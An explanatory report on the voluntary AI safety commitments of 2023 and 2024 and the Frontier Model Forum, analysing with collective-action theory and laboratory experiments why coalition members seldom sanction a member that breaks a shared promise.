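# Why industry coalitions rarely sanction members who break shared AI safety commitments

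## What AI companies have promised and who could punish a breach

AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023. They made some of them to governments, at the White House and at international summits, and six large American developers also run their own joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. The promises include testing a model before release, guarding it against theft and publishing the test results.

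If a company signs one of these pledges and then releases a new model without the tests it promised, the other signers have very little formal power to respond. Neither of the two main pledges gives signers any power over one another, and the Forum has published no rule for removing a member and announced no removal. Rivals can still complain, criticise the company in public or stop cooperating with it without a rule. The record also covers only three years. Political parties, international organisations and trade associations have faced the same problem for much longer, and much of the evidence on how members treat a rule-breaker comes from them.

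In this report, a coalition is a group of companies, parties or states that share membership or have made a joint pledge. A commitment is a public promise about conduct that several members have made in the same or similar words. A breach is doing what a commitment rules out or failing to do what it requires, though members may well dispute whether one has occurred. A peer sanction is a penalty that fellow members, or a body they run, impose on a member for a breach.

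### The White House commitments of 2023

The first joint pledge dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI that September. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

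The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text, and three of the eight duties are concrete enough to show what a breach would look like. Signers promised that their own staff and outside experts would red-team every major new model within the pledge's scope, which means deliberately trying to make the model do harm. The testers must check, among other things, whether the model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, helps with hacking or can copy itself. Signers also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model. Only staff whose job requires access may have it, and the company must run a programme to detect insider threats. Finally, signers promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering its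 safety evaluations, limitations, effects on societal risks and adversarial testing results.

The other five commitments concern information sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The published report, which developers usually call a system card or model card, describes how they tested a model and what risks they found. Outsiders rely on these cards. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skill. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) cites Anthropic's own system card for this claim. The reporting duty also matters for enforcement because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it is the only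 one of the eight under which companies agreed to make information public. A rival can see when a system card is missing, but not who has access to the model's weights.

Some of these duties apply only to frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Which models qualify changes as models improve. Lawmakers have tried to define the term by the amount of computing used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York. The White House set no numerical threshold. Its July 2023 commitments that mention particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Wang and colleagues note that by September the administration had changed the comparison to the signer's own current best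 model.

Under the July wording, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models without having to red-team them or report on them. The September wording requires both for each new model that is the company's own best so far.

The text does not provide for checking compliance or responding to a breach. The White House described the pledge as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended it to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so enforcement was to come from law. Until then, the administration promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", in a statement that Wang and colleagues quote, but it created no mechanism to monitor their conduct before it left office in January 2025.

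A rival would also struggle to prove an accusation. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, gave an example in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures. Companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but a reward scheme that excludes many of the flaws in the models themselves arguably still complies. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty scoring the signers. The text contains no test of when a company has done enough, so they first had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. Anyone who wants to punish a breach has to do similar work first, and the accused company can reject the indicators.

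### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. The group was more international than the one that signed at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere, which had signed both sets of commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more signatories by February 2025.

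Signers promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they will measure and manage severe risks from their frontier models. The framework must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable". According to the UK government's press release, copied on the Longterm Wiki, signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise goes further than anything in the White House text because it could oblige a company to give up a product.

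Each company sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, so the same conduct can be a breach for one signer and allowed for another. A company may also avoid a breach by loosening its framework before it crosses a threshold. Rivals could object to the change, but they would have to argue about what the company should have promised, which is harder than showing that it broke a promise.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, groups the companies' duties under three outcomes: they manage the risks, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and are open about their approach with outsiders, including governments. The companies thus report on themselves. No clause appoints anyone to verify the reports or sets a consequence for a breach, and Wang and colleagues class the Seoul text with other voluntary measures that carry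 no penalty for noncompliance. The British hosts showed little interest in discussing enforcement. A reporter for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, given reports that companies had not yet honoured an earlier one about access for testers. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

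In both pledges, each company makes its promise to the public and to the governments that convened the signing. The texts create no membership, meetings or officers, so the signers have no organization from which to expel another company. A host government could presumably remove a company from its list, but that sanction would come from a government rather than from the other signers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

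In one White House commitment, signers promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and exchanging information about risks. In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, and in May 2024 the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. Meserole named the same six members in June 2026. (The Forum's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes officials from every member except Meta, but the Forum has not said that Meta has left.) Ten of the sixteen White House signers have never belonged to the Forum, and neither have Mistral, Samsung or Zhipu. Any discipline the Forum imposed would therefore reach only a minority of the companies that have made the promises.

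The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations. Its executive director answers to an operating board, and the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists six board members, each an employee of a different member company. They include Anthropic's head of global affairs, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders also planned an advisory board, according to their July 2023 statement on the Longterm Wiki, but the Forum's current summary of its governance does not include one. In its 2024 tax return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces in part, the Forum reported a single class of voting members, so the four founders do not appear to outrank the two later entrants. If this board had to judge a breach, one member would work for the accused company and the other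 five for its competitors.

Members' fees pay for the Forum's work. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies contributed equally to the 2025 revenue, each paid about $500,000, which is trivial for them, but expelling one would have cost the Forum a sixth of its income.

The conditions for joining are stricter than anything the Forum says about staying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out three criteria:

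- Frontier capability. The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. For this purpose the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the best model of the day.
- A track record of safety. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, support safety research, and have review processes that can delay or suspend the deployment of a model.
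- Support for the Forum's mission. The company must take part in workshops and other activities and contribute money for at least three years.

One could read the Forum's membership criteria as continuing duties, since the page uses the phrase "member firms must", but the Forum describes no later review of whether members still meet them. The criteria also do not mention the White House or Seoul commitments, so breaking a Seoul promise would not in itself break any published Forum rule. A member that stopped disclosing its safety guidelines, however, would fall below the standard it met on entry.

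The Frontier Model Forum has no public rule for suspending or expelling a member. None appears on its membership page, in its annual report or in its summary of its governance. Its *Publications* list of September 2026 contains 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, public comments and news, but no bylaws, code of conduct or disciplinary procedure. The news items record the admission of two members and no suspension or departure.

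The Forum may have an expulsion clause in bylaws that it keeps private. Other industry bodies have such clauses. The TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, requires a super-majority of its board to expel a member, according to its *Bylaws Summary* (2023). A private clause would at least warn members, but outsiders could not invoke it or tell whether the board had considered using it and declined.

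The benefit that a Frontier Model Forum member might miss is access to information. All six members are party to an agreement, signed in March 2025, to share three kinds of it. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists them: flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards); threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate models; and signs that models are acquiring dangerous capabilities, for instance in biological weapons or hacking. The agreement is voluntary, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, so members could punish an offender by telling it less, without anyone outside knowing.

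### From private complaint to refusal to deal

Peer sanctions form a rough ladder, from those that cost the punisher almost nothing to those that could do serious damage to both sides.

| Peer sanction | What fellow members would do | What they have to work with now |
|---|---|---|
| Private complaint | Raise the matter with the company, directly or at a Forum meeting | Needs no rule; outsiders cannot observe it |
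| Public criticism | State openly that the company broke its promise | Needs no rule; open to any signer of either pledge |
| Loss of shared information | Stop passing on warnings about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | A voluntary agreement among the six Forum members |
| Loss of a board seat | Remove the company's representative from the Forum's board | One seat per member; no published rule on removal |
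| Suspension | Take away membership for a time | No published rule |
| Expulsion | Take away membership for good | No published rule |
| Refusal to deal | Decline to sell the company computing power, software or other services | Needs no membership; competition law may forbid a joint refusal |

Sanctions on the lowest rung are hard to count. If members mostly complain in private, the public record will make them look more passive than they are. On the top rung, competition law may forbid a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors not to deal with another firm, even when the motive is safety. Companies are wary of that law in much milder matters. Meserole told Congress that effective sharing of security information within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow.

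Many parties besides a company's peers can punish it for breaking a safety promise. A regulator can fine it where the promise has become law, a court can award damages, customers can leave and investors can sell. Staff can resign or go to the press, as an OpenAI whistleblower did over what Transformer describes as rushed testing of GPT-4o. None of these is a peer sanction, even when it hurts the company more than expulsion from the Forum would. A company may keep its word because it fears regulators or customers, in which case its good record would not be evidence of enforcement by its peers.

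The categories overlap in this industry. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three rent out computing power that other developers depend on. If one of them cut off a fellow signer for breaking a pledge, that would be a peer sanction, whatever contract it relied on, but a cutoff over price or strategy would not be. Public criticism should also be classified by its motive, because rivals have commercial reasons to criticize each other.

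Members can also use delegated enforcement, which gives the power to judge or punish breaches to a non-rival, such as an auditor, an independent board or a government agency. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that three of the Forum's members want a body modelled on FINRA, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. The plan surfaced in the same month as a new White House accord and some weeks before another joint pledge, the Paris Call, so the 2023 and 2024 texts are no longer the only relevant ones.

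Fellow members have a motive to punish a company that breaks its commitments, because one company's failure can harm the others' standing with the public and lawmakers, an effect researchers call reputational spillover. But while all of them would gain from the punishment, each would prefer that another member take on the burden of imposing it, which is the second-order free-rider problem. The accused company also has an exit option, meaning what it can expect if it leaves the coalition instead of accepting the sanction. That option looks comfortable for a member of the Forum, which would lose some useful warnings and a seat on the board of a small nonprofit but could keep selling its models without interruption.

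## Why punishing a fellow member rarely pays: the theory

The reasoning behind the second-order free-rider problem goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and they all agree about the goal. Social scientists had assumed that it would, much as a person would. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who want a tariff to raise the price of their crop. If the tariff passes, growers who paid nothing towards the campaign get the higher price too, so each grower has a reason to let the others pay. Economists call a benefit that reaches every member of a group, including those who did not help to pay for it, a collective good.

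Olson made an exception for small groups, and the Frontier Model Forum, with six members, is one. A member who acts alone in a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, which may be enough to make acting worthwhile, whereas in a group of a million it would get a millionth. Members of a small group also notice what the others do, so they can bargain. Olson's argument therefore allows for a coalition of six to act, but implies that it will usually do less than would suit its members, because each one stops contributing when its own share of the benefit no longer makes contributing worthwhile.

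### The second-order free-rider problem

Olson thought that large groups needed selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has done its part, such as a union's picket line. But somebody has to supply the penalty. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, pointed out that punishing a shirker is itself a collective good, since everyone benefits when the shirker starts contributing. This creates the second-order free-rider problem, a name in use by the time of Heckathorn's (1990) *Modeling the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*. A first-order free rider skips the tests it promised and benefits from the reputation that other companies' testing has earned, while a second-order free rider does all its own tests but leaves others to confront the company that did not.

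In Oliver's model, a member should punish when the expected improvement in other members' conduct is worth more to it than the punishment costs. This can be true even of a member who would not find it worthwhile to cooperate, because punishing and cooperating have different costs. Some groups also give people incentives to punish. In Oliver's example, fund-raisers offer business leaders lunches and newspaper acknowledgements for pressing their employees to give. The Turkana of Kenya rely on informal punishment to get people to take part in warfare. When Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, presented them with invented cases, they also wanted to punish people who had failed to punish others. The AI pledges contain nothing similar, so a company that stays silent about another signer's breach breaks no promise of its own.

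### A condition for punishing

Suppose one member has broken a commitment and the others are considering a particular sanction. Six quantities matter to their decision. Two are probabilities, and the other four are measured in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

- p is the fall in the chance of another breach.
- s is the loss from reputational spillover that each member avoids if that breach does not happen.
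- d is the benefit to each member of being seen to keep its distance from the offender.
- e is the chance that the offender leaves the coalition because of the sanction.
- v is what its departure would cost each remaining member.
- c is the cost of leading the punishment, including the work of gathering evidence and the risk of retaliation. Only the leader pays it.

A member that lets somebody else lead gains p·s + d − e·v. The leader gains the same amount minus c. A company acting in its own interest will therefore lead only if

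p·s + d − e·v > c

while a coalition with n members besides the offender is better off punishing if

n × (p·s + d − e·v) > c.

The second-order free-rider problem arises when the group's condition holds and the single company's does not.

Suppose one of the Forum's six members breaks a commitment, and let p = 0.3, s = 10 and c = 8 (invented values), with the other terms set to zero for now. Each of the other five members would gain 3 from punishment, or 15 in total. This is well above c, so the group should punish. But a company that led would gain 3 and lose 8, while one that waited would gain 3 and lose nothing, so no single member will lead.

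If the five split the cost, each would pay 1.6 and keep 1.4. But that requires an agreement, and each company would do better if the other four made one without it. One member might instead have a much larger stake than the rest. In Olson's version of the condition, a member will pay for a collective good alone if its share of the group's total gain exceeds the cost divided by that total. Here the threshold is 8/15, or about 53%, and an equal share is only 20%. A company that received 9 of the 15 would act alone, and the other four would pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

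### What a shared reputation is worth

All of the benefit in the example so far depends on s, so it matters how much one member's breach harms the others. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, treated a group's reputation as the average of its members' past conduct. Outsiders rely on this average when they know little about a particular member. Such a reputation matters only if outsiders see some but not all of each member's conduct. They would judge each member on its own record if they saw everything, and no member would have a reason to protect the group's name if they saw nothing.

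AI companies are probably somewhere in between. Customers can tell OpenAI from Google, so they need not blame one for the other's faults. But very few customers can tell whether either company properly tested if a model could help someone make biological weapons, and a failure of this kind at one company could cast doubt on all AI companies.

Tirole also distinguished between two ways of excluding an offender. In the first, customers refuse to deal with a person whose record is bad. In the second, the group removes the offender, as when a car manufacturer dismisses careless workers because buyers do not know who built their cars. A coalition that expels members to protect its reputation is using the second method, but it can do so only if it knows more than customers about who was careless. Peer punishment is therefore most likely to work where members can see who broke the rules and the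 public cannot. Rival AI companies may know no more than the public about the quality of the tests behind a published system card.

In Tirole's model a bad reputation also lasts. A temporary rise in corruption puts newcomers under suspicion, and because nobody trusts them anyway, they have little reason to stay honest. A short crackdown does not undo the damage, although Tirole presents this result as an example, not a general theorem. If coalitions work the same way, members gain most from punishing the first breaches. Once the public already expects the worst, one more breach does the other members little further harm, so s shrinks and they have less reason to punish.

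### The exit option

The economist Albert Hirschman described two options for a dissatisfied member, which are to leave (exit) or to stay and complain (voice). An accused company can do either. Lenox's 2003 working paper, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that a firm can escape punishment by leaving a voluntary programme, because the industry cannot force it to take part. Political parties have a similar difficulty. In the formal model of *Keeping Parties Together*, factions have a reason to split off when there is a viable alternative outside the party.

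In the example, suppose that the sanction has an even chance of driving the offender out (e = 0.5) and that each remaining member would lose 4 if it left (v = 4). The expected loss is 2 each, so each member's gain falls from 3 to 1. The five gain 5 in total against a cost of 8, so the group loses 3. Free riding then no longer explains inaction, because even a leader who cared only about the group would let the breach pass.

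Oliver gives reasons to think e and v are often high. People tend to resent being punished, even when they accept the rule behind it. They may retaliate, or stop wanting to contribute to anything that benefits their punishers. The rest of the group tends to distrust even a reformed offender, which pushes the offender further away. Oliver concludes that groups are most likely to expel such members permanently, and so lose numbers in the conflicts where they need them.

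A departure is especially harmful to a coalition if the commitment costs money to keep. Olson considered producers who agree to restrict output to raise the price. A single producer outside the agreement can expand its sales and take the gains, so the agreement may need every producer. Each can then demand special treatment in return for staying. A joint promise to hold back dangerous models has the same weakness, because a company that quit could release its model and win customers from the companies that waited. Expelling a company would leave it in the market with one fewer promise to restrain it.

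Club theory, another branch of economics, deals with what members lose by leaving. A club good is a benefit that members can keep from outsiders but share among themselves without using it up. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the idea to voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to pollute less than the law allows. The club good is the programme's brand, which marks a firm out to customers and regulators as cleaner than its competitors. A firm that leaves loses the brand, and perhaps also the value of equipment and training it bought for the programme. Investors may also penalise firms for staying outside a programme, even if they don't reward firms for joining.

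Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" a programme can use to protect its brand from members who do not meet its standard: outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions. All three have drawbacks. Stricter rules make the brand more credible but raise the cost of membership, so fewer firms may join, and a programme with few members is less well known. Sponsors therefore have to consider that punishing a member might deter other firms from joining as well as drive the offender out.

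Many coalitions provide few benefits that they could withdraw to punish a member. Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness*, calls climate initiatives with fluid membership and few exclusive benefits "pseudo-clubs". They attract many participants because joining demands little and sanctions are minimal, and they can still do useful technical work, such as solving problems in measuring greenhouse gas emissions. The Seoul commitments look like a pseudo-club, since most of what signers get is also available to companies that don't sign. The Forum is closer to a real club because only its members take part in its information-sharing agreement, but it is doubtful that any of them depends on the information.

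So far the example has left out d, the benefit of being seen to keep one's distance. If d = 1 for each of the five, each gains 2 and together they gain 10, which exceeds the cost of 8 by 2. A company that led would still lose 6. If the public gave credit only to the company that spoke out, that company would need a d of more than 7 to come out ahead. This may be realistic after a disaster, when customers and legislators want to know where every company stands.

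Suppose the offender is the largest member. Losing its money, expertise and credibility would hurt the coalition more than losing a small member's, so let v rise from 4 to 8. Each member's gain then drops to zero, and the group loses the whole 8.

| Invented case, with five other members and c = 8 | Gain to each | Gain to all five | Group's result after cost | Result for a lone leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
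| p = 0.3, s = 10 | 3 | 15 | +7 | −5 |
| Offender may leave: e = 0.5, v = 4 | 1 | 5 | −3 | −7 |
| Members benefit from keeping their distance: d = 1 | 2 | 10 | +2 | −6 |
| Offender is the largest member: v = 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The other terms would probably change too. A large company's breaches attract more attention, which raises s, though s would have to exceed 15 before the group gained from punishing. But a large company can also manage better alone (a higher e) and do more harm to anyone who crosses it (a higher c). On Olson's argument, it would normally be the member most likely to take on enforcement, so the coalition loses its most likely punisher when that company is the offender.

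### Why small penalties are easier

Peer enforcement does work in some places. Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed shared land and water for generations, including a federation of nine irrigation associations on the Philippine island of Luzon. The river destroys the farmers' dam at least once a year, sometimes three or four times, and they rebuild it by hand. In 1980 working members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid labour and turned up for roughly 94% of them. The associations fined absentees, and five of the nine collected every fine. By-laws usually allow an association to suspend or expel offenders and confiscate their land.

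Almost every term in the condition favours enforcement here. The federation divides the dam into sections, and the teams work in sight of each other, so they find out who is absent without extra effort. A fine is small compared with a share of irrigated land, so hardly anyone would leave over one. Members also expect their children to farm the same plots, so they value future cooperation.

Ostrom compared such communities and found principles that long-lived institutions tend to share. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* states that monitors are users themselves or are at least partly accountable to the users, and that violators are likely to receive "graduated sanctions", which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. The condition shows why starting small helps. In the invented coalition, a private warning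 might lower its sender's payoff by only 1, cut the chance of another breach by 0.15 and have a 0.05 chance of driving the offender away. With s = 10 and v = 4, each member would gain 0.15 × 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.3 from the warning. This is more than the sender would lose by sending it, so one company would do so without any agreement with the others.

The warning has to have some effect, however. A Philippine farmer who ignores one may eventually lose land, but an AI company that ignores a warning from the Forum faces no published penalty. If p falls from 0.15 to 0.05, each member gains 0.3 and nobody sends the warning.

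A coalition can also make one punisher responsible for all sanctions, so that members no longer wait for each other to act. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* found that a sole punisher sustained cooperation in laboratory games about as well as many punishers did.

### Precedents, vague promises and rare sanctions

The condition leaves out the possibility that each of the five other members may one day break a commitment itself. Suppose a member sees a 20% chance that it will be the next offender, and the same sanction would cost it 10. A strict precedent then has an expected cost of 2, which cancels the member's whole gain in the third row of the table. A company that is sure of its own compliance would benefit from a strict rule, because the rule would burden its competitors but not itself. The companies with the weakest compliance would probably argue for leniency, and a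 majority might join them if the commitment is hard to keep.

Vague promises make matters worse for the accuser, because a breach is much easier to dispute than absence from a day's work on a dam. If there is only an even chance that others will accept that a breach took place, the expected benefits p·s + d in the third row fall from 4 to 2. The accused company may resent the accusation just as much either way, so e·v stays at 2 and nothing is left to offset c, the burden of leading. That burden would also grow, because the accuser must first work out what the promise required, as Wang and colleagues had to do for the White House commitments.

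Finally, a lack of punishment is hard to interpret. If a coalition never punishes anyone, its members may all fear punishment, or they may all know that it will never come. Oliver points out that a threat of punishment uses the fewest resources when it works, since nobody has to carry it out if everyone complies. Enforcement can also go in cycles. When nearly all parents have their children immunised, authorities may stop pursuing the rest, then start again once the number of unvaccinated children becomes a danger. A period without punishment could fall in either half of such a cycle.

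Rare sanctions are therefore weak evidence unless we know how many breaches there were. A coalition that has never sanctioned a member may have had no breaches or ten. Even good compliance may not mean that the threat of sanctions worked. Potoski and Prakash note that credible programmes tend to attract firms that already did more than the law required, and that researchers struggle to find out what those firms would have done without the programme.

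### When the punisher is a rival

Unlike a politician, who usually gains nothing when voters leave a disgraced colleague for another party, an AI company may gain a good deal when customers leave a competitor. In the third row of the table, a lone leader loses 6. If it expected to win business worth 7 from the offender, it would come out 1 ahead and would punish without waiting for anyone. Commercial rivalry can solve the second-order free-rider problem by giving the leader a private reward.

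Olson's distinction between two kinds of group helps explain why coalition members do not always punish a rival that breaks a commitment. Firms selling in the same market want fewer competitors, because one firm's sale is another's loss, while firms lobbying the government want as many allies as they can get. AI developers belong to both kinds of group, since they compete for customers but share an interest in persuading legislators that the industry is trustworthy. Driving a member out of the coalition weakens their lobbying and does little to help the remaining members win customers.

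Rivalry can also remove the motive for stopping breaches. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, describe research on American brewers in the years before national prohibition. When one state banned alcohol, the number of breweries in neighbouring states rose. But when too many neighbouring states had bans, the number fell, because the bans threatened the legitimacy of the whole trade. Similarly, an AI company might profit from a competitor's scandal as long as the public blames only the competitor. For that company, s is negative, and it would prefer the breach to be repeated.

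Other members also have good reason to distrust a rival who accuses a fellow member. Yue and Ingram report that after a sweatshop was discovered in El Monte, California, in 1995, some apparel firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops with their main competitors. The competitors suspected that the alliance was another form of competition, and the attempts failed. An AI company that called for a competitor's suspension would meet the same suspicion even if the charge were true. If several companies acted together, competition law might treat the sanction as a group boycott, which makes criticism safer because one company can do it alone.

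### Predictions

If this account is right, the record of parties, international organisations and industries should show the following patterns. Each concerns the share of known breaches that members punish, because the number of punishments alone means little.

1. Members use warnings and criticism much more often than suspension, and suspension more often than expulsion.
2. Small or easily replaced members receive harsher treatment than the largest ones for similar breaches.
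3. Sanctions are more common where members would lose something they need by leaving. Where leaving is cheap, coalitions either tolerate breaches or lose the offender.
4. Members punish more when a breach is public and outsiders blame the whole group for it. They often act only after a scandal, when keeping their distance is most valuable.
5. Clear rules that members can check cheaply lead to more punishment per breach than broad promises do.
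6. Coalitions punish more reliably when they pay someone to do it, or give the job to a body that does not compete with the accused, than when they wait for a volunteer.
7. Rivals readily make accusations that could win them customers, but seldom join in a sanction that would cost them money. A coalition of competitors that expelled its largest member at real expense to themselves, with no regulator or scandal forcing them to act, would be strong evidence against the account.

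## Experiments on punishing members of one's own group

The condition for punishing assumes that each member cares only about its own gain. But in laboratory experiments, many people pay to punish someone who takes advantage of their group, even when they have no chance of getting the money back.

### Paying to punish

Economists study this behaviour with public-goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared project, which pays every member the same amount whatever they contributed. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) reports such a game with 112 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member,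 so contributing one cost the contributor 0.6 tokens and earned the other three a total of 1.2.

Each student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could buy points against them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. Only the buyer paid for the points, and the price rose with the number bought: 1 token for 1 point, 4 for 3 and 30 for 10. Players who bought no points paid nothing, which made this a small-scale version of the second-order free-rider problem. If all the players were selfish, nobody would buy points, so nobody would have a reason to contribute either.

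Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the experimenters reshuffled the others after every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment possible | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

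Players mostly punished people who had contributed less than the rest of the group, and they bought more punishment points when the shortfall was larger. This usually raised contributions. In the groups that stayed together, 89% of players punished for holding something back contributed more in the next round.

The results from the reshuffled groups are harder to explain with the theory. A player there had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again, so any improvement in their conduct would benefit somebody else. In the condition's terms, p·s was close to zero for the punisher while c was not, yet players still punished. Fehr and Gächter suggest that people strongly dislike being the "sucker" who cooperates while others take advantage. If so, punishing out of anger gives the leader a private reward, much as winning a competitor's customers would.

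In the groups that stayed together, punishment also lowered total earnings for the first three rounds before raising them, by about 20% in the last round. In the reshuffled groups, it raised earnings only in the last two rounds. Some players punished generous contributors, and a questionnaire after the experiment suggested that revenge was one of the reasons.

### Voting a member out

Expulsion is closer to what a coalition might do. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16 for 15-round games. Players received ten experimental dollars per round, and each dollar contributed paid 20 cents to every member. After every round but the last, they could vote to expel people, and anyone named by at least half the group had to leave. Expelled players spent the remaining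 rounds in a second group, where they received half the income and most soon stopped contributing. Players paid 25 experimental cents, or about one real cent, for each vote to expel someone, but only if the expulsion succeeded.

Without votes to expel members, contributions fell from 67% of players' money in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students played with voting, contributions began at 83% and reached almost 98% by round 12. Groups rarely had to expel anyone, removing fewer than three of their 16 members on average. Low contributors often received a few votes and gave more in the next round, so an unsuccessful vote served as a free warning, like the mild first penalties in Ostrom's irrigation associations.

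Players voted against nobody on 73% of the occasions when they could vote, and 22% of them went through a whole game without casting a vote. The remaining players cast enough votes to make the threat of expulsion credible. Players who contributed less themselves tended to cast more votes against low contributors, but every person the groups expelled was the lowest or second-lowest contributor.

Expulsion cost the group money because most expelled players had still been contributing, on average just over six dollars in their final round, which was worth $1.20 to each other member. But in a group that had just gone from 16 members to 15, a remaining player would recover that loss if the other 14 each contributed about 43 cents more. The loss was small compared with the effect of expulsion on everyone who stayed. A coalition of six that loses its largest member has only five others whose better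 conduct could make up for the loss.

Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when no vote could follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that fear of expulsion had sustained contributions and had allowed little trust to develop. In a follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote to expel only after round five. One version added a vote on punishment after round ten, and players contributed more in the rounds before it. A company that expects its coalition never to vote on expulsion is in much the same position as a player in the last round.

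### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2012) accepts that these experiments measure a real motive but doubts that costly punishment by individuals holds groups together outside the experiments. In the anthropological record, people mostly punish in ways that leave them little worse off. An anthropologist who recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the bushmen of Botswana found hardly any in which the punisher suffered a material loss. The Hadza of East Africa usually deal with a lazy or stingy person by moving camp. Chaldeans in Detroit reproach each other openly over small matters such as recycling but handle serious offences through gossip.

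Guala also describes the charters that villages in Trentino, in the Italian Alps, used from about 1200 to 1800 to protect their common pastures. The villages appointed guards, who kept a third of every fine and so had a financial reason to punish. Yet the guards collected most of the fines from trespassers and few from fellow villagers. The villagers may have obeyed the rules, or their neighbours may have preferred to scold them rather than have them fined.

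Retaliation may explain some of this caution. Most experiments do not let targets retaliate. In the few that do, targets avenge about a quarter of the sanctions, and cooperation declines much as it does without punishment. Punishment also stops raising cooperation significantly once it costs the punisher more than about a third of the harm it does to the target. A company that publicly accuses a competitor could easily face both problems, because the competitor can accuse it in return and the accusation may damage the industry's reputation as well as the competitor's.

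Simon Gächter replied in a commentary on Guala's article that punishment should be rare wherever it works. Oliver had made the same point about threats. Gächter cited an experiment in which 17 groups of three played for 50 rounds. Players used 14.2% of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5.1% in the second, when they contributed 17.6 tokens out of 20. Groups that could not punish contributed 6.4. In the median group, nobody punished anyone after round 18, and everybody contributed the maximum.

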